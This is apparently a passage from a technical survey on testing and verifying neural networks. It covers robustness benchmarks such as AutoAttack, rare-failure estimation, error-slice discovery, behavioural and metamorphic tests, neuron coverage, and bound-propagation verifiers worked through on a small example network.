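Most evaluations of image classifiers now use AutoAttack, a set of attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

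AutoAttack contains four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and maximise different loss functions, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth changes random square patches of the image without using gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its variety and its automatic checks that each search has converged. The paper also cites a 2019 checklist for evaluators that includes using an attack adapted to the particular defence, which a fixed package can't supply.

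Some evaluations still overestimate robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that measured robustness depends heavily on the attack's settings and implementation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". One of its examples is defences that clean images with a diffusion model, an image generator that works partly at random. These defences looked stronger than they were because evaluators had cleaned each image only once and used faulty gradients. Another example is TRADES, a well-established training method that hides gradients under some settings.

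Adapting attacks takes expert time, and language models may do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published defences and asked the agents to break those defences. One agent succeeded on 13 percent of the real defences and another, with a stronger model, on 21 percent. These results are from March 2025, and current models would probably do better.

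### What random testing can establish

Random testing remains useful for estimating how often a model fails. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, n independent random trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For example, a thousand trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.3 percent.

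That requires a lot of testing when failures are rare. At Waymo's rate of roughly one school-bus citation per 1.2 million miles, a tester would need about 3.6 million miles of similar driving for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million fault-free miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles before release, or 300 million by the 3/n rule.

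The limit also holds only for the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled. Suppose someone tests "y ≤ 1.5" on the example network but draws both inputs from [−0.7, 0.7]. In that range, y never exceeds 1.4, so a million trials would all pass. The 3/n rule would then put the failure rate below 0.0003 percent, although about 14 percent of inputs in the full square violate the specification.

### Rare failures of trained agents

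Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, wanted to find rare failures faster. They tested *agents*, models that choose a series of actions over time. One agent drove a car in a racing simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell. The search could choose the shape of the track or the starting pose of the body. Each run, or episode, ended only in success or failure, so the search had no graded score to improve.

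A typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure, more than the agent was trained on.

The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from its training, when earlier and weaker versions had failed more often. They also gave the predictor the training stage of each record as an input. To search for a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. This saves computation because making a prediction takes far less computation than running an episode.

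The figures below are for the median of five agents in each task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. With the predictor's training time included, the search was still 27 and 61 times faster, respectively. A simpler method, which replays the starting conditions of failures seen in training, needed about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid agent. For one agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle all the old cases but still failed on others.

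The approach depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new weakness, the predictor has no examples of it.

Kohli and colleagues describe a second approach from the same group, *derivative-free* search, which varies the environment directly to minimise the agent's expected reward. It suits mazes because a wall is either present or absent, which leaves no gradient to follow. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues optimised the layout of 3D mazes to make navigation agents fail. These agents matched human performance on average, but the search found mazes in which they completely failed to reach the goal.

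Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple, and the agents kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls. Other agents, including some with quite different architectures, also failed on the same mazes. This makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one set of weights, and suggests a shared gap in what the agents had learned. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure rate.

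### Importance sampling and splitting

A search that concentrates on difficult inputs finds failures quickly but doesn't show how common they are. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that favours likely failures, and gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The average weight per draw, counting passes as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under p.

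In the example network, the 0.25 percent of inputs that break "y ≤ 1.99" all have x1 above 0.9, so a tester can limit sampling to the strip where x1 lies between 0.9 and 1. The strip is a twentieth of the square, so each failure gets a weight of 0.05. About 5 percent of draws fail, and multiplying by 0.05 gives the true failure rate of 0.25 percent. A hundred draws contain about five failures, compared with a quarter of one when sampling the whole square. But if the tester also restricted x2 to positive values and assumed that this covered every failure, the estimate would be half the true rate.

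Uesato and colleagues built q from their failure predictor f. They show that the estimate varies least when q is proportional to p times the square root of the true failure probability. Their program therefore accepts each random starting condition with probability √f and runs the agent only on the accepted ones. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

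The estimates also helped to choose between models. Among 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training, 36 had never failed by the end of random testing, so there was no way to rank them. Importance sampling identified an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen. The method can still make an agent seem safer than it is if the predictor assigns a very low risk to conditions that do cause failures, because the program then rarely tries them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

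*Splitting* needs no predictor but does need a graded score. It breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For the example network,

P(y > 1.99) = P(y > 1.5) × P(y > 1.9 | y > 1.5) × P(y > 1.99 | y > 1.9)

The three factors are about 14, 18 and 10 percent, and their product is 0.25 percent. The program starts with a population of random inputs and replaces those below the first level with copies of the survivors. It then moves the copies at random, without letting them fall below the level, so that they spread out before the next round. The share that survives each round estimates one factor. Splitting would not have suited the driving and humanoid tests, because their episodes give only a pass or a fail, with no intermediate levels to set.

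### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied these ideas to text. They used language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and asked how often random text would make a given token (a word or part of a word) the model's top prediction. They drew the text from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) samples. Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model, so plain random testing would almost always give an estimate of zero.

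Two of the methods use importance sampling. One uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, replacing one token at a time, so it can also detect effects that depend on a combination of tokens.

The other two methods record the model's internal values on ordinary text, fit a distribution to them and calculate how much of that distribution would produce the target, so they don't have to search for a failing input. The better of the two splits each recorded vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples become 4.3 billion.

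Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Its simpler version did better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. But Wu and Hilton give an example in which any search must fail. In it, a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would return zero, but treating the hash as random makes it easy to estimate the probability of any given output.

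They also point out that engineers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this is ordinary adversarial training, but methods based on internal values would allow a new kind of training. The experiments are a long way from that use. The tokens in the test texts were independent of one another, and the event was always a single output token, which a simple filter could block. The harmful behaviour that people worry about usually takes many tokens.

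In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) followed up with a form of splitting that works on a model's internal values. They fit a distribution to the vectors just before the output layer, then move a population of such vectors towards the target one level at a time. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model.

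The ranking changed when underestimates were penalized more than overestimates. Wu and Hilton had used a measure that gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 to one ten times too high. The older method of recombining vectors could score best under such a measure, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer it for that reason, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may prefer the less biased method. Both methods depend on assumptions about the internal values, and neither supplies an input that an engineer could run to confirm the failure.

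## Finding groups of inputs on which a model fails

Engineers can rarely tell what to change from a single failing input. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, imagine a company testing an object detector for self-driving cars. If its engineers learn that the detector misses stop signs in snow, they can collect more winter footage or delay the launch in snowy regions. To make either decision from a set of failed photographs, they first need to identify what the photographs have in common.

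Researchers call a describable group of inputs a *slice*. An *error slice* is one where the model's error rate exceeds its overall error rate by more than a chosen margin. Because an error rate is an average, the model's result on a single input can't prove or refute that a slice is an error slice.

If a table has columns for age and hospital, a program can compare error rates across those groups. Images usually have no such columns. For example, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) mentions models that detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest drains used to treat them. These models often fail on patients without a drain, who may still be waiting for treatment, but the X-ray files may not record which patients have a drain.

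### Slice discovery step by step

Suppose a classifier gets 400 of 10,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 4 percent. The test set includes 200 images taken in snow, and the classifier gets 60 of those wrong, or 30 percent. The snowy images make up 2 percent of the test set but account for 15 percent of the errors. Reducing their error rate to that of the other images would lower the overall rate only to about 3.5 percent, so the problem is hard to detect from the overall rate.

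Nobody has labelled the images as snowy. Domino, the best-known early method for this situation, carries out the first three of these steps:

1. *Turn each image into a vector.* Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP also turns text into vectors, and places a picture of a snowy street near the words "snowy street".
2. *Cluster the vectors, taking errors into account.* Clustering by appearance alone would mix failures with successes.
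3. *Describe each cluster.* Domino averages the vectors in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the best match from a list of phrases. For a cluster of snowy stop signs, the subtraction removes most of "stop sign" and leaves the snow.
4. *Test the description on fresh data.* Engineers collect new images that fit the words. If the 30 percent rate is real, 200 new snowy images will contain about 60 errors. If snow makes no difference, they will contain about eight.

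For the second step, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. The probability that an image belongs to cluster j is proportional to

P(j) · P(z | j) · [P(c | j) · P(ĉ | j)]^γ

where z is the image's vector, c its correct label and ĉ the model's prediction. With γ = 0, only appearance counts. A larger γ favours clusters whose members share the same kind of mistake, such as stop signs that the model labels as something else.

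The search should use images from outside the training set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems, each with a known weak slice to recover. Domino found 36 percent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, the phrase it ranked highest as a description of the slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the cause of the weakness. The researchers warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

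### False alarms from testing many slices

Chance is an implausible explanation for the 60 errors in the snowy slice, because 200 randomly chosen images would almost never contain that many. Smaller increases in error rate are harder to judge. Suppose a program checks 1,000 slices on which the model is no worse than elsewhere, and flags any slice whose error rate would be that high by chance at most 5 percent of the time. It will raise about 50 false alarms. A slice with 14 errors in 200 images, an error rate of 7 percent, could be one of them.

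Retesting the 50 false alarms on fresh data at the same 5 percent level leaves two or three. A tester can also demand stronger evidence from the start by dividing the 5 percent by the number of candidates, here 1,000. The resulting threshold of 0.005 percent per slice makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it discards many real, moderate weaknesses.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m candidates by p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance), finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most q·k/m, and reports the first k candidates. When the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the reported candidates is at most q.

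Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied this problem using a language model's wrong answers. Their procedure, JANUS, shuffles each yes/no property across the questions to create decoys with no real link to the errors. It keeps only the properties with larger gaps in error rate than the decoys would produce by chance, then checks them on held-out questions.

On a test built for the study, the model failed on 65 percent of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5 percent of the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. It confirmed no patterns on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that the model had no groups of questions on which it failed unusually often, because JANUS misses most gaps in failure rate at these sample sizes. In simulations, it confirmed a true gap of 5 to 15 percentage points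 less than 10 percent of the time, and it reached 80 percent only when the gap was about 36 points or more. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which doesn't use decoys, selected the same patterns as JANUS and raised fewer false alarms.

### Do slices help people find real failures?

A slice that is easy to describe can still be misleading if it leaves out other inputs that fit the description. Suppose instead that the 10,000 images include 1,000 snowy ones, and the model gets 40 of them wrong, the same 4 percent error rate as on the full set. An automated method might group those 40 with 60 of the snowy images the model gets right. The group would contain only snowy images and have a 40 percent error rate, even though the model does no worse on snowy images than on others. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) raises this objection to automated discovery in general, because the methods search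 for weak areas without checking that they have included every example of the concept.

Johnson and colleagues measured how often this sort of mistake happens. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the detector's errors. The researchers then looked for images that fit each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

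Of the descriptions that could be checked, 73 percent were correct for Domino groups, 49 percent for PlaneSpot groups and 35 percent for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60 percent of the time, about the same as the 61 percent for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

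The study was small, and the researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching images. Still, it is good evidence that the fourth step is essential, since about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong even with the better method.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

After Domino, many researchers switched from clusters to tags because, according to *FailureAtlas* (2025), clusters were hard to interpret. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, tags each image with attributes such as "night" or "occluded". A program then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. The resulting slices are readable, but a list of tags can't easily express a relation such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person".

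*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses full sentences instead. A language model writes sentences describing conditions that might cause failures, drawing on general knowledge and descriptions of the data. A vision-language model scores how well each object in a picture fits each sentence, and the method keeps a sentence if errors become more common as the score rises.

GH-ESD identified expert-defined slices more precisely than HiBug2, a leading tag method. Its *precision at 10*, the share of a discovered slice's top ten items that belong to the true slice, was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD also produced 102 candidate slices, compared with HiBug2's 3,666, so people have far fewer to review. Retraining a detector with extra weight on partly hidden bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised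 it to 28.6.

However, the benchmark was easier than real use. Zhang and colleagues built it themselves and replaced every wrong prediction outside the expert-defined slices with the correct answer, which removed scattered errors that could have made the search harder.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to using an outside model to describe groups of failures, because its descriptions may not match the reason for the failure. For example, one earlier method produced the keyword "native" for a group of women whom a classifier had labelled as men. CB-SLICE works on *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. It clusters the failures by their concept predictions and reports the concepts that most affect membership of each cluster.

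In a task that added two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE showed that the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2. On a standard test with birds on misleading backgrounds, CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 of 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.62 to 0.72 for Domino on the same models. CB-SLICE needs this special type of model and good concept labels, so it can't be applied directly to most deployed networks.

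These two methods are probably the strongest of the period for their respective uses, but published scores are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for Domino on the same bird data. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where the difficult groups are rare, which may explain much of the difference in scores.

### Behavioural tests

Slice discovery can only find failures in the data people have collected. Testers can also write new inputs for each ability that a model should have. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for doing this with language software. The tester lists abilities, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each:

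- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers.
- An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant, such as a city's name, and requires the prediction to stay the same.
- A *directional test* makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint must not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Templates turn one idea into hundreds of sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial sentiment models in late 2019, with these failure rates:

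| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a location (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a negative phrase (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Negate a negative opinion at the end: "…but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

These products have changed since then, but the results show that a model can do well on a benchmark and still have many failures. Two research models in the same study scored above 91 percent on benchmark sentences that contained negation, yet failed many of the simple negation tests.

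CheckList also helped people test more thoroughly. In a two-hour experiment with 18 practitioners, those who used the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. Using CheckList in a five-hour session, a Microsoft team found many previously unknown bugs in its product.

### Metamorphic tests

Invariance and directional tests are examples of *metamorphic testing*, which checks how the output changes when the input changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. If someone loosens the conditions of a database query, for instance, the query must return at least as many rows as before.

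*Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) describes NOMOS, a language for writing such requirements. A NOMOS specification contains conditions on the inputs, code that runs the model, and a condition on how the outputs must relate. NOMOS automatically turns the specification into a testing program. For example, to test a model that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, the program takes a person's record from the test data, makes a copy with one to ten more felonies, and checks that the predicted risk for the copy is no lower than for the original.

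Enişer wrote 32 properties for models that handle tables, images, speech, text and simulated control tasks. With 5,000 tests per property, NOMOS found violations of 26. In one neural network, adding misdemeanours to a person's record lowered the predicted risk in about 620 of the 5,000 tests. A decision tree trained on the same data had no violations of that property. Passing these tests can mean little, though. Four of the six properties without violations held because the feature in question almost never affected the prediction.

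The example network illustrates the same weakness. Changing the sign of x2 swaps h1 and h2, so y should stay the same. The faulty model g = max(0, 2·x1) also passes this test because it ignores x2. A directional test exposes the fault. At x1 = 0, raising x2 from 0 to 1 should increase the output, but g stays at 0.

### Tests written by models

Language models can now write many of these tests. In an early system, AdaTest (2022), a language model proposed tests with guidance from a person. AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs, according to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024).

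Newer systems need less guidance. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to ask questions about images that a second model will answer incorrectly. The trained questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best untrained one, and covered 11 skills that the other methods never tested. A third model judges the answers, so the judge's mistakes can look like failures of the model under test.

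*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also tests the explanation of each failure in agents that carry out computer tasks. For example, if an agent finishes a calculation but never saves the report, the system builds new tasks with different data that also require a saved file. If there are at least three new tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, the system attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. If the error never recurs, the original task probably caused it.

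Before using a generated task, the system checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails, and a separate agent looks for loopholes. The system produced 536 descriptions of shared errors from 1,244 failures. Human reviewers accepted 90 percent of the descriptions it had assigned to failures and rejected 83 percent of similar but wrong ones.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure how many lines of code their tests run, because a faulty line can't cause a failure until it runs. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. The 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits covered only 58 to 84 percent of the units in three networks, which seemed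 to leave room for better tests.

Later work cast doubt on coverage as a measure. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100 percent of the units, and reports that new failures still appeared after coverage was complete. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that limited correlation as its main finding.

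In the example network, the single input (0.5, 0) activates both units, so it gives full coverage. Its output is 1, which meets the specification "y ≤ 1.5", but the output for (1, 0) does not.

Researchers have also proposed finer measures, some of them before these criticisms appeared. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an early one, which divides the range of values that each unit takes on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. With four sections between 0 and 2, this would work in the example, because any test that puts h1 above 1.5 also puts y above 1.5. *NPC* (2022) measures coverage of decision paths through the network. But even in this example, covering every combination of active and inactive units isn't enough, because the inputs (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0) cover all four combinations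 without breaking the specification.

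## Bounding every output at once

To prove a specification, a verifier has to account for untested inputs too, so it computes bounds on the output that hold across the entire region. If it proves that y stays below 2.3 on the whole square, then "y ≤ 2.5" holds at all of the square's infinitely many points.

Exact limits on a network's outputs are slow to compute. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) points out that finding the smallest change that alters a ReLU network's prediction is NP-complete, so known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Bound propagation* is much faster because it accepts limits wider than the true range. Its results are sound, provided the program handles rounding errors correctly, but incomplete.

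### Intervals

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network and passes these limits through one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a midpoint m and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and constants B turns these into

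m′ = W·m + B
r′ = |W|·r

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because each input can move in whichever direction raises the sum. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

In the example network, both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1. The two sums, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, therefore have midpoint 0 and radius 2, so they lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. Adding them gives the familiar loose bound y ≤ 4. The limits before this addition are all exact, but the bound on y is loose because h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1).

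The same weakness affects proofs of local robustness. The label "high", which requires y > 1, holds throughout any box around (1, 0) with a radius ε below 0.5. Intervals give each sum a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, so they prove only that y ≥ 2 − 4ε. This guarantees the label only for radii below 0.25, half the true limit.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a network with no ReLUs takes two inputs between −1 and 1, computes their sum and difference, then does the same to the results, and so on for ten layers. Each pair of layers doubles both of its inputs, so the final values stay between −32 and 32. But the interval radius doubles at every layer, which gives bounds of −1,024 and 1,024.

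Engineers can avoid some of this loss at the output, because a classifier's label depends only on the differences between its logits. Suppose h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and the two logits are h1 + h2 and h1. Bounded separately, the logits range from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 2, so the second could seem to exceed the first by as much as 2. Gowal and colleagues subtract the formulas before applying any bounds. The difference is then h2, which is never negative, so the second logit cannot exceed the first.

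Computing interval bounds is fast, taking about as long as running the network twice. On ordinary networks the bounds are often too loose to prove anything useful, but Gowal and colleagues found that training can adapt a network until its interval bounds are tight.

### Lines instead of limits

Intervals are loose because they ignore how each unit depends on the inputs. *Linear relaxation* keeps an approximation of that dependence. For each unit, the verifier finds one line that is never below the ReLU and another that is never above it, then adds up the lines instead of the interval limits.

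If a unit's sum z is positive throughout the region, the ReLU is just z, and if z is never positive, the ReLU is 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If z can take either sign, with l < 0 < u, the lowest possible upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2, so each unit is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

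and since x1 is at most 1, y ≤ 3. The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound is still too loose to prove "y ≤ 2.5".

Lines give much better bounds for local robustness around (1, 0). Both sums stay positive for any radius below 0.5, so the network computes y = 2·x1 throughout the box. The bound y ≥ 2 − 2ε is therefore exact, and it proves robustness at every radius where the network is robust. Bounds are usually tighter in small regions because fewer units can switch on or off.

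CROWN, the method Zhang and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to networks of any depth. It starts with the output, written as a weighted sum of the last layer's units, and replaces each unit with a line. For an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line where the unit's weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's units, and the method repeats the step until only the inputs remain. If the final expression is c·x + d and the region is a box with centre x0 and radius ε, its maximum is

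c·x0 + d + ε·(|c1| + |c2| + …)

The lines at each layer depend on that layer's limits, l and u, so the program has to compute those first, usually in the same way. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. They also derived lines for smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

### Choosing the lower line

For a ReLU that can switch, a·z is a valid lower line for any slope a between 0 and 1. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is 1/2 here. This proves only that y ≥ x1, and so y ≥ −1. A slope of 0 gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. CROWN chooses the slope separately for each unit, and Zhang and colleagues found that this increased the radius they could certify by up to 26 percent compared with Fast-Lin.

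But the best slope also depends on the property. Suppose the specification is "y ≥ x1", which is true everywhere in the square. If both units have slope a, the lower lines add up to 2a·x1, so

y − x1 ≥ (2a − 1)·x1 ≥ −|2a − 1|

Setting a = 1/2 proves the specification, while a = 0 or a = 1 proves only that y − x1 ≥ −1.

α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, finds good slopes with gradient ascent, the same kind of search PGD uses for counterexamples. In the example, lowering a from 1 raises the bound steadily until a reaches 1/2. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so stopping early costs precision but never soundness. Ladner and colleagues report that the program tunes the bounds on the intermediate layers together with those on the output.

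Tuning can't improve the bound y ≤ 3. Both units have positive weights, so the bound uses only their upper lines, which are already as low as possible.

### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* records which sources of uncertainty several values have in common. *RAZeR* (2026) defines it as the set of all points

c + β1·g1 + β2·g2 + … + βh·gh

where c is the centre, each g is a fixed vector called a generator, and each β can take any value from −1 to 1. A box is a special case in which every generator affects only one coordinate.

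In the example, let x1 = β1 and x2 = β2. Then z1 = β1 + β2 and z2 = β1 − β2, with no loss. Zonotopes pass through any linear layer exactly, so they would give the correct limits of ±32 in the ten-layer network above. A ReLU that can switch needs an approximation. The usual one puts it in a strip with parallel edges, here between z/2 and z/2 + 1, and uses a new symbol for the position within the strip:

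h1 = (β1 + β2)/2 + 1/2 + β3/2
h2 = (β1 − β2)/2 + 1/2 + β4/2

Adding these gives y = β1 + 1 + β3/2 + β4/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches CROWN's, but the lower limit is worse than the one from intervals because the bottom edge of the strip goes below zero. A verifier can compute both this range and the interval range, then keep the tighter limit at each end.

Each switching unit adds a symbol, so the description grows as it passes through the network. A program eventually has to merge symbols to save memory, which loses some of the connections between values.

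*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives an idea of how much those connections can help in networks that read text one character at a time. It tests how large a change to one character's vector can be proved harmless to a later prediction. One version of its verifier stores accumulated approximation errors as intervals, and another gives the errors their own symbols. On six samples from a GRU, an older type of recurrent network, the interval version could not prove a change of any size harmless once the changed character was 128 or more steps back. The version with symbols still proved changes with radii of 0.042 to 0.115 harmless at 1,024 steps, but took 135 seconds instead of 3.

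The outcome depended on the network. For Mamba, a newer recurrent design, the interval version still worked at 1,024 steps, with radii of 0.024 to 0.057. Even the better GRU radii were probably far too small, since in an initial test PGD found no change within a radius of 10 that altered a prediction eight or more steps later.

### Duality

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues approached the same problem through optimisation. Kohli and colleagues describe the method as a search for the largest violation of the specification, made manageable by *duality*. The dual of a maximisation problem is a second problem, and any valid solution to it gives an upper limit on the maximum of the first.

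The example network shows how this works. Let z1 and z2 be free numbers between −2 and 2 that don't have to equal x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. For each one, subtract the mismatch multiplied by a number λ. The quantity to maximise becomes

[max(0, z1) − λ·z1] + [max(0, z2) − λ·z2] + 2λ·x1

At a real input there is no mismatch, so the expression equals y. The expression's maximum is therefore at least the true maximum of y, whatever λ is. It is also easy to compute, because z1, z2 and x1 now appear in separate terms.

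With λ = 0, the mismatch has no effect, and the bound is 4, the same as the interval bound. With λ = 1/2, each bracket is at most 1 and the last term is at most 1, so the bound is 3. No other value of λ gives a lower bound here. A real network has one multiplier for every unit, and a program adjusts them all to lower the bound. The program can stop at any point and the bound will still be valid, as with the slopes in α-CROWN.

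### The one-unit barrier

Lines, zonotopes and duality all give an upper bound of 3 on y in the example because they constrain each unit separately. At the input (1, 0), both sums equal 1, and the upper line allows a unit whose sum is 1 to be as high as 1.5. So h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfies all of these constraints, and y would then be 3. To rule this point out, a verifier needs a constraint that involves both units together.

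Salman and colleagues examined this limit in 2019 by putting the methods that relax one unit at a time, both direct and dual, into a common framework. They then computed the best bound the framework allows for a range of image classifiers. That bound only slightly narrowed the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so better slopes or faster solvers alone would not have closed it.

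Intervals have a more surprising theory. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that any continuous function on a bounded region has a ReLU network that approximates it closely and has nearly exact interval bounds. The looseness therefore depends on how a network computes its function. The example network can be rewritten to show this by adding one unit at the end:

y′ = 2 − max(0, 2 − y)

Since y never exceeds 2, y′ equals y at every input. But the interval bounds are now −2 to 2 for 2 − y, 0 to 2 for the new unit, and 0 to 2 for y′, the last of which is exact. This trick requires knowing the answer in advance, and it doesn't make intervals exact in every smaller box. The same three researchers proved in 2021 that intervals' limits cannot be avoided in general. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that intervals cannot prove.

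### Bounding several units together

One way around the barrier is to constrain groups of units together. In the example, z1 and z2 can't both be large, because |z1| + |z2| equals twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which is at most 2. Each ReLU's output is at most the absolute value of its input, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Adding this one inequality gives the exact maximum and proves "y ≤ 2.5".

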